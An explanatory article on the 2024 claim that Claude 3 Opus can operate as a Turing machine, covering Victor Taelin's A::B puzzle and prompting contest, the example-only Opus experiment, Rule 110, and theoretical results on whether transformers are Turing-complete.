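# The 2024 claim that Claude 3 Opus can operate as a Turing machine

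## The A::B puzzle and the $10,000 challenge of April 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, a large language model, in early 2024. That April, a Twitter post reported that the model could operate as a Turing machine. According to the post, it had learned the rules of a symbol-rewriting puzzle from worked examples alone, then applied them for 24 steps without an error. Victor Taelin, a developer, had created the puzzle, called A::B. Shortly before the post, he had presented it as a task that models of this kind would never master, and had then offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong. The puzzle is part of a broader dispute over whether a program built to predict text can also carry out an exact procedure step by step without error.

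### Turing machines and language models

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that hold one symbol each, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in front of it and uses the table to find, for that symbol and its current state, what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines can imitate all the others. A system that can do this is called Turing-complete, or universal. Given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

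A language model works on tokens, which are units of text and often only parts of words. It reads a row of tokens, predicts the next one, adds it to the row and repeats. Its context window is the most text, in tokens, that it can take into account at once. This limit distinguishes it from a Turing machine, whose tape is endless. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, states formally that any deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape.

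In-context learning happens inside that window. A model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training), and loses the skill when the examples are removed.

### How A::B works

The puzzle has four symbols, `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. The position of the `#` gives each one a direction, so `A#` and `B#` face right while `#A` and `#B` face left. A problem is a row of these symbols. Whenever two neighbours face each other, one of four rules applies, as Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, sets them out:

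- `A# #A` becomes nothing
- `B# #B` becomes nothing
- `A# #B` becomes `#B A#`
- `B# #A` becomes `#A B#`

Like letters cancel, in other words, and unlike letters swap places. The solver keeps going until no two neighbours face each other, and whatever remains is the answer. (Taelin calls the symbols "tokens", but they are not the model's tokens, and a model may well split `A#` into two pieces.)

Taelin's worked example starts from `B# A# #B #A B#` and takes three steps. The middle column below counts the pairs, adjacent or not, in which a right-facing symbol comes before a left-facing one.

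| Row | Pairs left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `B# A# #B #A B#` | 4 | swap `A# #B` |
| `B# #B A# #A B#` | 3 | delete `B# #B` |
| `A# #A B#` | 1 | delete `A# #A` |
| `B#` | 0 | none |

Every instance ends because each step lowers that count. A swap reverses one such pair and leaves all the others as they were, so the count drops by exactly one. A deletion removes the pair and any other pair that involved either symbol, so the count drops by at least one. As long as the count is above zero, some right-facing symbol has a left-facing one immediately after it, so the solver can always apply another rule.

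The same count limits how many steps a computation can take. A row with *r* right-facing and *l* left-facing symbols starts with at most *r* × *l* pairs, and for a fixed number of symbols the product is largest when *r* and *l* are equal. Twelve symbols therefore need at most 6 × 6 = 36 steps, and 20 symbols need at most 10 × 10 = 100. Six `A#` followed by six `#B` take all 36 steps, because nothing cancels and every `#B` has to pass every `A#`.

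The order of the steps doesn't change the final row or the total number of steps. Each symbol faces only one way, so it can belong to only one applicable pair at a time, and two available rewrites never involve the same symbol. A solver can therefore do them in either order, or both at once.

A shortcut also gives the answer without any rewriting. It looks at the A-symbols alone and treats `A#` as an opening bracket and `#A` as a closing one. Swaps never change the order of the A-symbols among themselves, and deletions remove only matching pairs, so the A-symbols that survive are the unmatched brackets. The same method works independently for the B-symbols. The answer lists the left-facing survivors first and then the right-facing ones, each group in its original order.

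The 12-symbol example in Taelin's contest rules is a convenient check:

`A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#`

All seven A-symbols are `A#`, so none cancels. The B-symbols are one `B#` followed by four `#B`. The `B#` cancels with the first `#B`, leaving three. The answer is three `#B` followed by seven `A#`, which is the solution Taelin gives. Applying the rules one at a time gives the same result in 12 steps, of which one is a deletion and 11 are swaps.

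The puzzle is easy for anyone who sees its structure, and a few lines of code solve it at any length. It is interesting as a test when a model solves it the slow way, one rule at a time, because the model then has to copy out the row repeatedly and change only the two symbols the rule allows.

### Taelin's claim

Taelin's tweet that started the argument began "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve", according to a copy that a user of the prediction site Manifold made for the market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*. "GPTs" means language models built on the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that nearly all of them use. Taelin wrote that most children could read, learn and solve the puzzle in a minute, while every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that GPTs cannot reason outside their training data and will never develop new science.

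Taelin's longer statement in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, published with the prize, is more careful about what is at stake. Taelin argued that transformers of any size cannot sustain long symbolic manipulation, and that long reasoning consists of such manipulation. Learning new concepts and proving hard theorems require long reasoning, and often take people years of continuous work, so Taelin concluded that GPTs will do neither. Taelin limited this argument to transformers and expected that another kind of AI would eventually solve the problem.

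This argument depends mostly on length. Suppose that a model gets any single step wrong 1% of the time and never corrects the error. It will finish a 6-step instance correctly about 94% of the time, a 24-step instance 79% of the time and a 100-step instance only 37% of the time. A model could therefore look competent on short rows and still be useless for a derivation of several thousand steps. But the puzzle directly tests only the premise about transformers. The argument also assumes that scientific reasoning is at bottom a long chain of exact rewrites, which no result on A::B could confirm.

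Critics quickly accused Taelin of moving the goalposts, because his tweet had shown a 7-symbol instance, `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, while the prize was for 12 symbols. He replied that the 7-symbol row was only an example and that it had not occurred to him that people would take it for the challenge. He apologised to those who had, and conceded that on that reading his original statement was "absolutely wrong", since GPTs obviously could solve 7-symbol instances. He added that there are only about 16,000 of them (4^7 = 16,384), few enough to put every solution in a prompt. The solutions would not have fitted into the 8,000 tokens he allowed contestants, but his point about memorisation is fair, since there are nearly 17 million 12-symbol instances.

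The contest was harder than the puzzle in the tweet mainly because a prompt had to work on random instances and get nearly all of them right, whereas a single lucky answer had been enough for people replying to the tweet. The move to 12 symbols did not, on average, make the computation longer. By Taelin's figure, a random 12-symbol instance takes about six steps, while the 7-symbol row in the tweet happens to take seven (it reduces to `#A B# B#`).

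Taelin rejected the objection that children would fail too. He answered that swapping six pairs of symbols is simpler than addition, and that schools teach long division, which is much harder, in third grade. He was confident that an average child could learn the puzzle unaided, but he cited no trial with children. His evidence about people came from the Mathematical Tables Project, an American programme of the 1930s and 1940s whose human calculators, by his account, multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. Those were practised workers, so the comparison better supports his remark that a dedicated human could get through 100 steps than his claim about children. When others objected that people make mistakes and then fix them, he told contestants to have the model review its own work.

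He also wrote in advance that a win would not show that GPTs could solve the problem in general. He said he had chosen 12 symbols to make a solution possible and had already seen some promising prompting techniques. He predicted that no GPT would ever solve 20-symbol instances without running code.

### The contest

A contestant's entry was a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, which could contain anything, including the rules, worked examples, program code and offers of money. Taelin gave the model this prompt with a random 12-symbol instance, and the model had up to 32,000 tokens in a single answer to work through the problem and state the result. It could not run code, use the internet or receive extra training on the puzzle. Only transformer models that were already public were eligible, and Taelin recommended Claude 3 Opus and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. To win, a prompt had to solve 45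 of 50 instances.

The test instances needed between 0 and 24 steps, so they did not include the longest 12-symbol computations, which take 36. Contestants had until April 10 to post a cryptographic hash of their prompt, a short string that hides the text but lets them prove later that they already had it. The prize would go to whoever posted the earliest hash of a working prompt.

Some people questioned the ban on running code. Taelin argued that outside tools let a model handle problems people have already solved, but don't give it the ability to solve new ones. Prompts could still include code as text. A commenter called mateon1 wrote a prompt in which the model plays a computer terminal and "executes" a Python program by predicting its output line by line. The prompt failed on the open-weight Mixtral models, which made many rewrites that no rule allows, such as rewriting `A# A#`, where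 both symbols face the same direction.

Contestants put much of their effort into making each step hard to get wrong. In a prompt of April 7, paolobrasolin (2024), in *A::B prompting challenge*, has the model first translate the four symbols into the single letters A, B, Y and Z. The model then alternates between lines that give the current row and lines that name the rule it is about to apply, with brackets around the letters involved. The prompt also instructs it to take "EXTREME care" to change nothing outside the brackets. The renaming probably helps by itself. A commenter on the Manifold page suspected that part of the problem was how models split `A#` and the other symbols into tokens. The commenter tried single letters and a few extra instructions on the 7-symbol puzzle, and GPT-4 made only one mistake.

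According to the AINews newsletter *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, early attempts with leading models succeeded about 10% of the time, and within 48 hours the success rate was above 90%. The user futuristfrog, whom Taelin also calls Bob, wrote the winning prompt, and Taelin declared the challenge beaten. The rules allowed only existing models and no retraining, so the improvement had to come from better prompts and a better choice of model. The early failures are therefore weak evidence about what the transformer architecture can or cannot do.

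It is less clear how much credit the model deserves. One trader on Manifold called the solution "comically long and verbose" for so small a problem, and thought a model would find it much harder to succeed from the bare problem statement. The winning entry refuted the claim Taelin had staked his money on, that a transformer cannot reliably follow the rules over a couple of dozen steps. It did not show whether a model could devise such a careful method unaided.

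Taelin then offered a second prize of $2,500 for the cheapest solution, with a lighter test in which a prompt had to solve ten of 12 instances. The prize went to the user choltha, who credited the prompt to another contestant, aniemerg. The entry used Claude 3 and cost $2.76 for all 12 runs: $1.62 for about 108,000 input tokens and $1.14 for about 15,000 output tokens. Choltha had first tried Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model in the same family, but could not get it to solve ten. Another entry, by IronChariot, solved eight. It got only one instance wrong, and on the other three it hit an output limit of 4,096 tokens before reaching an answer.

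The user ismellpillows reported 11 correct out of 12 with gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, for $1.85 in total, but this cheaper entry did not win the prize. According to ismellpillows, the prompt's hash was posted before the deadline; choltha objected that the evaluation log was not, and ismellpillows did not press for the money. Twelve runs are too few for either result to establish a precise success rate, since a prompt that solved only 70% of instances would still get at least 10 out of 12 about one time in four. The GPT-4 run is still good evidence that Claude was not the only model that could solve 12-symbol instances with the right prompt.

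## What was run on Claude 3 Opus, and who reported it

In the experiment on Claude 3 Opus, the prompt contained only worked examples of A::B and no rules, so the model had to infer the rules before it could compute the answer to a new row. In contrast, the winning contest prompts owed much of their success to careful instructions.

A Twitter post announced the results in a few lines. The code is in *Opus as a Turing Machine*, a GitHub repository owned by the account SpellcraftAI. The repository has a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals give to papers, but its summary of the results is a single sentence.

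The user Gunnar_Zarncke published "Claude 3 Opus can operate as a Turing machine" on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, on 17 April 2024, a week after the contest deadline. The link post contains the text of the Twitter post, a link to the code and a few remarks by Gunnar_Zarncke, who called the result "the fully general counterpoint" to Taelin's challenge. The post does not appear on the LessWrong page of Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher who published separate experiments on language models there over the following months.

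### A prompt made only of examples

SpellcraftAI calls the written examples of computations "input tapes", so "tape" here can mean either an example or the row being computed on. According to the Twitter post, Opus was 100% accurate on more than 500 solutions of 24 steps each, with example tapes totalling 30,000 tokens. The wording suggests that Opus needed a prompt of about that size to be faultless at 24 steps, but the post gives no figures for shorter prompts.

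The prompt has room for roughly 30 to 50 examples. A 24-step computation on 12 symbols, written out in full, has 25 rows and at most 300 symbols. If each symbol takes two or three tokens, one example fills 600 to 900 tokens.

Someone who already knew that the puzzle works by rewriting neighbouring symbols could learn the rules from far fewer than 30,000 tokens of examples. Taelin's three-step example from `B# A# #B #A B#` uses three of the four rules, and one more line would show the fourth, for `B# #A`. Most of the 30,000 tokens therefore probably helped Opus apply the rules reliably rather than work out what they were.

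A few dozen examples cover only a tiny fraction of the nearly 17 million possible 12-symbol rows, so Opus had to generalise rather than look up its answers, unless the test rows came from a very small pool. It is also unlikely to have seen the puzzle in training, because the version Taelin recommended to contestants, claude-3-opus-20240229, has a date in its name more than a month before his tweet.

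By contrast, the prompt that Taelin published with the contest puzzle contains all four rules, one worked example and a request to compute a new row step by step. Contestants could leave out the rules and rely on examples, but they had only 8,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the Opus experiment used.

Long prompts also cost more. At the $15 per million input tokens that choltha quoted for Claude 3 in the contest, 30,000 input tokens cost 45 cents. The prize-winning cheap entry cost 23 cents per run for input and output together. If SpellcraftAI sent the whole prompt for every run, 500 runs cost about $225 for input alone.

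### Rule 110

SpellcraftAI also tried Opus on Rule 110, which updates a row of 0s and 1s. Each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours, and all the cells change at once. There are eight possible combinations, so the whole rule fits into eight lines:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | New value of the cell |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |
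| 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 |

The right-hand column, read downwards, is 01101110, which is binary for 110. The rule is named after this number, according to the encyclopedia article *Rule 110*. The new cell is 1 if the old cell or its right-hand neighbour was 1, except when all three cells were 1.

One update of a 12-cell row looks like this:

`0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1`

`0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 1`

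The third cell was 0, with a 0 to its left and a 1 to its right. The combination is 001, so the cell becomes 1. The eleventh cell was 1 between two 1s, so it becomes 0. The cells at the ends each lack a neighbour, which is commonly handled by either treating everything outside the row as 0 or joining the ends into a ring. Both methods give the same result for this row. SpellcraftAI did not specify in the summary which one the experiment used.

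SpellcraftAI reports that Opus learned from tapes to compute Rule 110 on a 12-cell row for 12 steps, which involves 144 cell updates. Rule 110 is more demanding per row than A::B, where only two neighbouring symbols change at each step and the rest are copied. Rule 110's patterns are also hard to extrapolate by eye. *Rule 110* describes behaviour between stability and chaos, in which localised structures form and interact.

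But there is much less evidence for this second result. SpellcraftAI said the accuracy over large runs was "not yet measured", so the claim may be based on a handful of successes.

Rule 110 is also a weaker test of learning from examples. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about it for decades, so a model trained on their work might recognise the pattern and recall the table instead of inferring it. A single update can also show the whole rule. The 12-cell example above includes all eight combinations, so anyone who knows that only the nearest neighbours matter could read the full table off those two rows.

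A third difficulty is that there are few possible rows. Twelve cells allow only 2^12 = 4,096 rows, and a 12-step tape can contain up to 13. Forty such tapes could contain 520 different rows, about an eighth of the total. Each row has exactly one successor, so when a new computation reaches a row that is in the examples, the model can copy what comes next. This could happen even if the examples and tests had no starting rows in common.

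### What 500 faultless runs establish

Only the A::B result comes with a number, 500 correct runs. This limits how high the model's failure rate can plausibly be, but it does not show that the rate is zero, because a model that sometimes fails can still have a long streak of successes.

If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of 500 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A higher failure rate would have made a perfect record less than 5% likely, so the failure rate per run is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

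Each run had 24 steps, so the 500 runs contained 12,000 steps without a mistake. If errors occur independently and with the same probability at each step, the corresponding limit on the per-step error rate is about 0.025%, or one error in 4,000 steps. The table shows what that rate would mean for longer computations, assuming that the model never repairs an error. The last column uses a lower rate, 0.0058%, at which there would be a 50% chance of completing all 500 runs without an error.

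| Length of computation | Success at 0.025% errors per step | Success at 0.0058% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 100 steps | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 78% | 94% |
| 10,000 steps | 8% | 56% |

This test is far stricter than the contest's, which allowed five failures in 50. Even if every contest instance had taken the full 24 steps, a model with a per-step error rate of 0.4%, 16 times the limit for Opus, would have been right about nine times in ten.

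Taelin predicted that no GPT would ever solve 20-symbol instances without running code. Those instances take at most 100 steps, so the 100-step row of the table bears on the prediction. If Opus kept the error rate measured at 24 steps, it would solve nearly all of them. But the rate could easily rise on 20-symbol instances, because each step requires more copying and offers more places to lose track, and by the later steps the model has much more of its own output to search through.

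The experiment's results are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 8% to nearly 100% on a 10,000-step computation. To show with the same confidence that Opus could finish 10,000 steps 99% of the time, a tester would need about three million consecutive correct steps, or roughly 124,000 runs of the kind SpellcraftAI made. Running longer computations would be a better use of the money, and would also test whether the error rate stays constant.

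The limit on *p* holds regardless of what happens inside a run, but it requires that the 500 runs were independent and that nobody chose when to count them based on there having been no errors so far. The Twitter post appeared while more tests were still running. If the prompt was expanded to 30,000 tokens because that size gave no errors on some set of rows, only results on other rows would be a fair test.

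### How the test rows were chosen

Neither the Twitter post nor SpellcraftAI's summary explains where the test rows came from, which matters because rows that need 24 steps are unusual. The average for 12 symbols is about six steps, so the experimenter must have searched for 24-step rows or constructed them. Each of these rows must have had at least ten symbols, since nine symbols allow at most 4 × 5 = 20 steps.

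Writing four `A#` followed by six `#B` is an easy way to get a computation of exactly 24 steps. But every step uses the same rule, so 500 such computations would be much weaker evidence than 500 varied ones. A convincing test would include a count of how often each rule was used.

Overlap between the examples and the tests is less of a concern than for Rule 110, because there are many more possible rows, but it could still matter if the rows were all generated by a method that produces little variety. Repeats among the 500 would also matter, because a model at the most deterministic setting tends to give the same answer to the same prompt, so a second run on an identical row adds almost no information.

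It is also unclear whether the experimenter judged a solution correct by checking every intermediate row or only the last one. The bracket-matching shortcut gives the last row without any rewriting, so checking only that row would not show whether Opus had carried out 24 exact steps. The task itself may also have differed, since SpellcraftAI's short description of the repository mentions "A::B reversal", a term Taelin does not use in the published rules. The term may just be another name for swapping symbols.

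Informal tests can easily go wrong, as one did in the comments under Taelin's challenge. A contestant offered a ChatGPT answer as evidence that a GPT-4 prompt worked. The row was `#B #B #B #A #B #B #A #B #B B# B# B#`, where no two neighbours face each other, so ChatGPT only had to repeat it. After Choltha pointed this out, the contestant posted a harder row that ChatGPT had also solved. Choltha then noticed that ChatGPT had run code, which the contestant had not known was against the contest's rules. The Opus test avoids the first mistake, because a row that needs 24 steps is not already solved.

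### The claim that GPT-4 cannot do it

The Twitter post also says that "GPT-4 cannot do this", but it gives no success rate and doesn't specify which version of GPT-4 the experimenter used or how many times it failed.

The result could depend entirely on which version of GPT-4 was tested. OpenAI had released several, with context windows ranging from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The smallest could not have held a prompt of 30,000 tokens, so its failure would reflect the size of its window and not its ability to learn rules from examples. A failure by the largest version on the same prompt would be much more informative about that ability.

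In a contest entry with a much shorter prompt, ismellpillows had shown that GPT-4 could carry out the computation under other conditions. Choltha, who admired that entry, described it as replacing the puzzle's symbols with other tokens. If awkward symbols were part of GPT-4's difficulty, raw tapes full of `A#` and `#B` would have put it at a disadvantage that has little to do with inferring rules.

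A narrower claim, that Opus could learn A::B from 30,000 tokens of examples and GPT-4 could not, is still plausible. An experimenter could test it by giving the same tapes to Opus and to a version of GPT-4 with a large enough context window, then repeating the test with the four rules stated at the top of the prompt. If GPT-4 failed only without the rules, its weakness would be in inferring them from examples. If it failed both times, the cause could be the length of the prompt, how it tokenizes the symbols, or its accuracy at each step, and the experimenter would have to vary those separately.

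## Whether the result makes Claude 3 Opus a Turing machine

Gunnar_Zarncke called the Opus result "the fully general counterpoint" to Taelin. "Fully general" suggests that Opus can carry out any computation, not only A::B. Besides the 500 runs, his LessWrong post, *Claude 3 Opus can operate as a Turing machine*, cites a 2021 theorem that transformers are Turing-complete.

One commenter congratulated Anthropic but found the feat unsurprising. To this commenter, the practical questions were how efficiently a language model can act as a Turing machine and whether anyone should want it to, since a few lines of ordinary code do the job with far fewer resources. The commenter still thought the result mattered because exact rule-following could be a foundation for rigorous reasoning, which requires more than plausible pattern-matching and which critics always say language models lack. The commenter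 thought it was arguably even more important that Opus had worked out the rules from examples, because this resembles discovering an unknown exact theory. Complexity limits how far any system can extrapolate this way, and the commenter wanted to know how close Claude came to those limits.

One respondent objected that the result was "completely not about performance", since people perform badly too, and said the ability to learn "fully general simulation" was what mattered. They compared this to going back to teaching computers maths and logic, but one level higher, because the model can understand them.

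The point about efficiency is correct, but it doesn't affect Taelin's claim, which was about what transformers can do at all. The reply goes beyond the evidence, because Opus had learned two systems and the accuracy figure covered only one. An experimenter would have to test a model on many randomly generated sets of rules to show that it can learn to simulate systems in general.

The title of the post can mean three different things:

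- Some choice of weights makes a transformer Turing-complete.
- A particular trained model correctly applies every rule of a universal system.
- A particular trained model carries out long computations without error.

The 2021 theorem supports only the statement about weights, while the Opus runs bear mainly on the one about long computations.

### What the 2021 theorem proves

In *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved that for every yes-or-no problem a Turing machine can decide, there is a transformer that can decide it too. The transformers in the proof are small, with one layer to read the input and three to write the output. Each output stands for one step of the Turing machine, and the transformer uses attention to search its earlier outputs for the tape symbol the machine needs next.

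The proof makes two assumptions that do not hold for Opus. One is hard attention, in which the network puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position and can therefore retrieve one symbol exactly. Real transformers use softmax, a function that gives every position some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) later proved a version of the theorem for softmax transformers that write out their intermediate steps.

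The other assumption is unlimited numerical precision. The network labels the *n*th position with the numbers *n*, 1/*n* and 1/*n*², and it needs more digits to keep these labels distinct as the text grows. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many labels. An earlier conference version, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), explains that a finite set of labels only enlarges the alphabet.

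Pérez and colleagues show that a transformer without position labels gives the same output for any two inputs that contain the same symbols in the same proportions. It can't distinguish `ab` from `aabb`, so it can't tell whether a string has an even number of `a`s, which a machine with two states and no tape can do. They therefore state that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing-complete. *Big Bird* (2020), a paper on transformers for long texts, calls arbitrary precision the "one unrealistic assumption" of the 2019 result.

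A longer context window would not remove this problem. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its working. The proof uses inputs that repeat a block, such as 1 + 1 + 1 + ... Each extra "+ 1" changes the correct answer, but the position labels eventually repeat and the smallest attention weights round to zero, so the network cannot keep giving a different answer for each length.

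The theorem also leaves open whether training ever produces suitable weights. Pérez and colleagues chose their weights by hand, and they note that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Their result counts against the idea that the transformer design itself rules out long symbolic manipulation, but it applies only to an idealised transformer and has almost no bearing on Opus.

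### Checking every rule of a universal machine

In 2023 Schuurmans tested an existing model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM, on every rule of a very small universal Turing machine. The machine, U15,2, has 15 states and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. If it reads a 0 in state A, for example, it leaves the 0 in place, moves right and enters state B. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases.

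A short Python program kept the tape in a memory outside the model. At each step the program retrieved the prompt for the current state, inserted the symbol at the current position and sent the prompt to the model. The model returned a line of text with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which the program used to update the memory. Schuurmans restricted the program to text matching and simple counting, which a finite automaton can do, so that the program's processing could not account for the universality.

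The model only had to evaluate one short "if" statement per step. Even so, some other models failed at this, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers when the statements also had an "else" branch.

If the model is deterministic, 29 correct answers are enough to prove that the simulation matches U15,2 for computations of any length. The model always chose its most probable output, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Suppose that the simulated tape, position and state match those of U15,2 after *k* steps. The next prompt must then be one of the 29, so the model gives the same correct answer as in the test, and everything still matches after *k* + 1 steps. The simulation and the machine start out identical, so by induction they match after every step, and there is no per-step error rate to estimate.

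One objection to the earlier result was that its Python program did too much of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, accepted this criticism and replaced the program with something closer to a language model's normal operation. They used a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step the system reads the first few symbols, finds the rule that matches them, adds its output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

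A small example shows how such a system can imitate a Turing machine. Each rule reads two symbols and copies the first to the end. A star marks the machine's position on its tape. A copied symbol gets a star if and only if the symbol after it had one.

`a b c* d`

`b c* d a`

`c* d a b*`

`d a b* c`

After three steps the star has moved from `c` to its left-hand neighbour `b`. The string works as a ring, so the order of the letters hasn't changed. Moving the star to the right is much harder because each rule depends only on the symbol it copies and the one after it, so information travels only to the left. The construction has to send signals round the ring many times. With *n* symbols in the string, one move of the Turing machine to the left takes 2*n* steps of the Lag system, and an ordinary move to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. For 100 symbols, the left move takes 200 steps and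 the right move takes 980,400, and each step is a separate call to the model.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated U15,2 into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt with the whole list of rules followed by two symbols, and found a wording for which it returned the right output in all 2,027 cases. The same induction then applies, but here the model only has to look up a pair of symbols in a list.

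Sixteen of the rules add two symbols to the string instead of one, and the system would not be universal without them. If every step added one symbol and deleted one, the string would keep its original length and could take only finitely many forms.

Outsiders can no longer check the Gemini result, because Google has retired the model. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans therefore repeated the test in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), using a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose weights are public. They used a smaller system of 1,857 rules and an automated search that revised the prompt based on the rules the model got wrong. With the final prompt, the model produced the correct output for every rule.

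They also obtained universality from untrained networks with random weights. For each network, they trained an encoder to turn the Lag system's symbols into inputs and a decoder to turn the outputs back into symbols, while keeping the network itself frozen. This worked for all 30 random starting points in each of three architectures, once the networks were large enough. The encoder and decoder, which were trained on all 1,857 rules, account for some of this success. But the result agrees with the 2024 paper, where Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a table predicting each symbol from the previous three can be enough to simulate any Turing machine when decoded in this way.

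Universality is a weak requirement, so a proof that Opus meets it would not show that Opus reasons better than a lookup table. Schuurmans and colleagues expected almost all current large language models to meet it, though they had tested only Gemini. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not give it more computing power. That conclusion supports the LessWrong commenter who cared most about how Opus had learned the rules, since examples alone were enough to program it.

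Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that when a language model fails at a reasoning task, the prompt is in principle at fault, because some other prompt would produce the right behaviour. This is true only in a weak sense, since the prompt that universality guarantees may be an encoded program for U15,2, which could need hundreds of thousands of calls for a single move.

### Why runs of A::B cannot show universality

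Some Turing machines run forever, and a universal system must be able to simulate them. A::B cannot, because it always halts. Its row also never gets longer, so it has no room for intermediate results that are longer than the input. Solving A::B perfectly at every length would show that a model can simulate one simple Turing machine. The post's title is fair in that narrow sense, since Opus did what such a machine would do for 24 steps, but the description "fully general" is not.

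The testing method matters as well as the choice of puzzle. An exhaustive check of A::B would be easy because its four symbols make only 16 possible pairs of neighbours, four of which need rewriting. If a program showed a deterministic model one pair at a time and made the changes itself, 16 correct answers would prove that the system could solve rows of any length.

In the Opus experiment, the model seems to have written out the whole computation in one answer. If so, each step adds to the text the model reads before the next, so its input is always new, and no number of correct steps can show by induction that later steps will be correct. This task is harder than answering 16 short questions, and it is closer to what Taelin said transformers could not do.

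Rule 110 would have been a better basis for the title. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that it is universal on an unlimited row, and it has only eight cases to check. A program that showed Opus three cells at a time could complete a proof like the one for U15,2 with eight prompts.

SpellcraftAI tested Opus on a row of 12 cells for 12 steps, which leaves out the features that make Rule 110 universal. A row of that size has only 4,096 possible states, so the computation must start repeating within that many steps, however accurately the model updates the row. Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal uses localised structures that carry information across an endlessly repeating background pattern. One copy of that pattern is 14 cells wide, so it would not fit on the row.

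Even on a long row, Rule 110 can simulate an arbitrary Turing machine only if an unlimited repeating pattern is there from the start. Computer scientists call such a system weakly universal. Schuurmans used Rule 110 in earlier versions of the 2023 paper but dropped it for this reason. U15,2 needs only a finite input on an otherwise blank tape, so it makes a more convincing demonstration.

### The finite-memory objection

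Schuurmans pointed out that a model with a bounded context window is only a finite automaton, because it can receive only finitely many different inputs. On a strict reading, then, Opus by itself is not Turing-complete, and following rules more accurately would not make it so.

The universality papers answer this by keeping the tape outside the context window. In the 2024 construction, the string can grow without limit while the model reads only its fixed prompt and two symbols at a time. Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided" because they add nothing except an extended form of decoding. But a language model normally writes each new token directly after the text it has read. Here it reads from the front of the string and its output goes to the far end, which they concede "might seem peculiar". Something other than the model still has to store the string and move the window along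 it.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that computing power belongs to the whole system, including the method for choosing what goes into the context window. Some coding assistants replace old text with a summary when the window fills up. A system that does only this has a fixed amount of memory, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton. A system that reads from the front and appends a single token at the end has more memory, in proportion to its input, but still not enough for universality. More flexible methods can be universal, although the model may contribute little to this. Cui and colleagues point out that any system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of which model is inside it.

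Qiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents, systems that call a model repeatedly and store the results. They proved that an agent built from fixed-precision transformers, unlimited memory and a few simple tools can simulate any Turing machine, although none of its transformers could do so alone.

Another reply to the objection is that physical computers are finite too. A laptop has limited memory, so it is strictly a finite automaton with an enormous number of states, yet people still call it a general-purpose computer. Lewandowski and colleagues describe such a machine as able to perform any computable task "within its available resources".

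This is a good reply to anyone who reserves the word "universal" for machines with unlimited memory, but the laptop is a fair comparison only for Opus with an external memory, and a poor one for Opus answering a single prompt. A laptop's owner can add storage and keep running the same program on the same processor. Opus has a fixed context window, and a version with a larger one would be a different system. Cui and colleagues make this complaint about many published proofs, which use a larger or more precise transformer for each longer input and so describe a family of models instead of a single one.

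However, memory did not limit Opus in the A::B experiment, because each computation added little to the examples already in the context window. So although the finite-memory objection refutes the literal claim that Opus is Turing-complete, it does not settle the dispute with Taelin over whether a transformer makes a mistake long before it runs out of memory.

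## How reliably models have carried out long computations since

Opus wrote out every row of its A::B computations. A month later, in May, meemi and Järviniemi (2024), in *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, measured what a model can compute when it may write only the answer. They wanted to know how much reasoning could go unseen, since people can read the steps a model writes out but not those it takes inside the network.

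They told GPT-3.5 to reply with a single number, so it had to do nearly all the work in one pass through its layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, the number of steps that one pass can do in sequence is also fixed. In one task, the prompt listed the values of a function *f* on the numbers 1 to 30 and asked for *f*(*f*(25)). The list gave *f*(25) = 20 and *f*(20) = 15, so the answer was 15. Before testing the model, they fine-tuned it on 900 such examples, training it further and changing its weights. Its accuracy fell gradually as the number of applications of *f* rose, until it was no better than guessing.

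The main question was whether the model could do two such computations side by side. It was almost always right when it had to apply two functions once each and add the results, but it failed when it had to apply each function twice. Nested arithmetic gave similar results. The model could follow one pile of rocks through five alternating additions and multiplications fairly accurately. With two piles, it managed only about three operations on one and one on the other, so splitting the work into independent parts did not let it do more steps in total.

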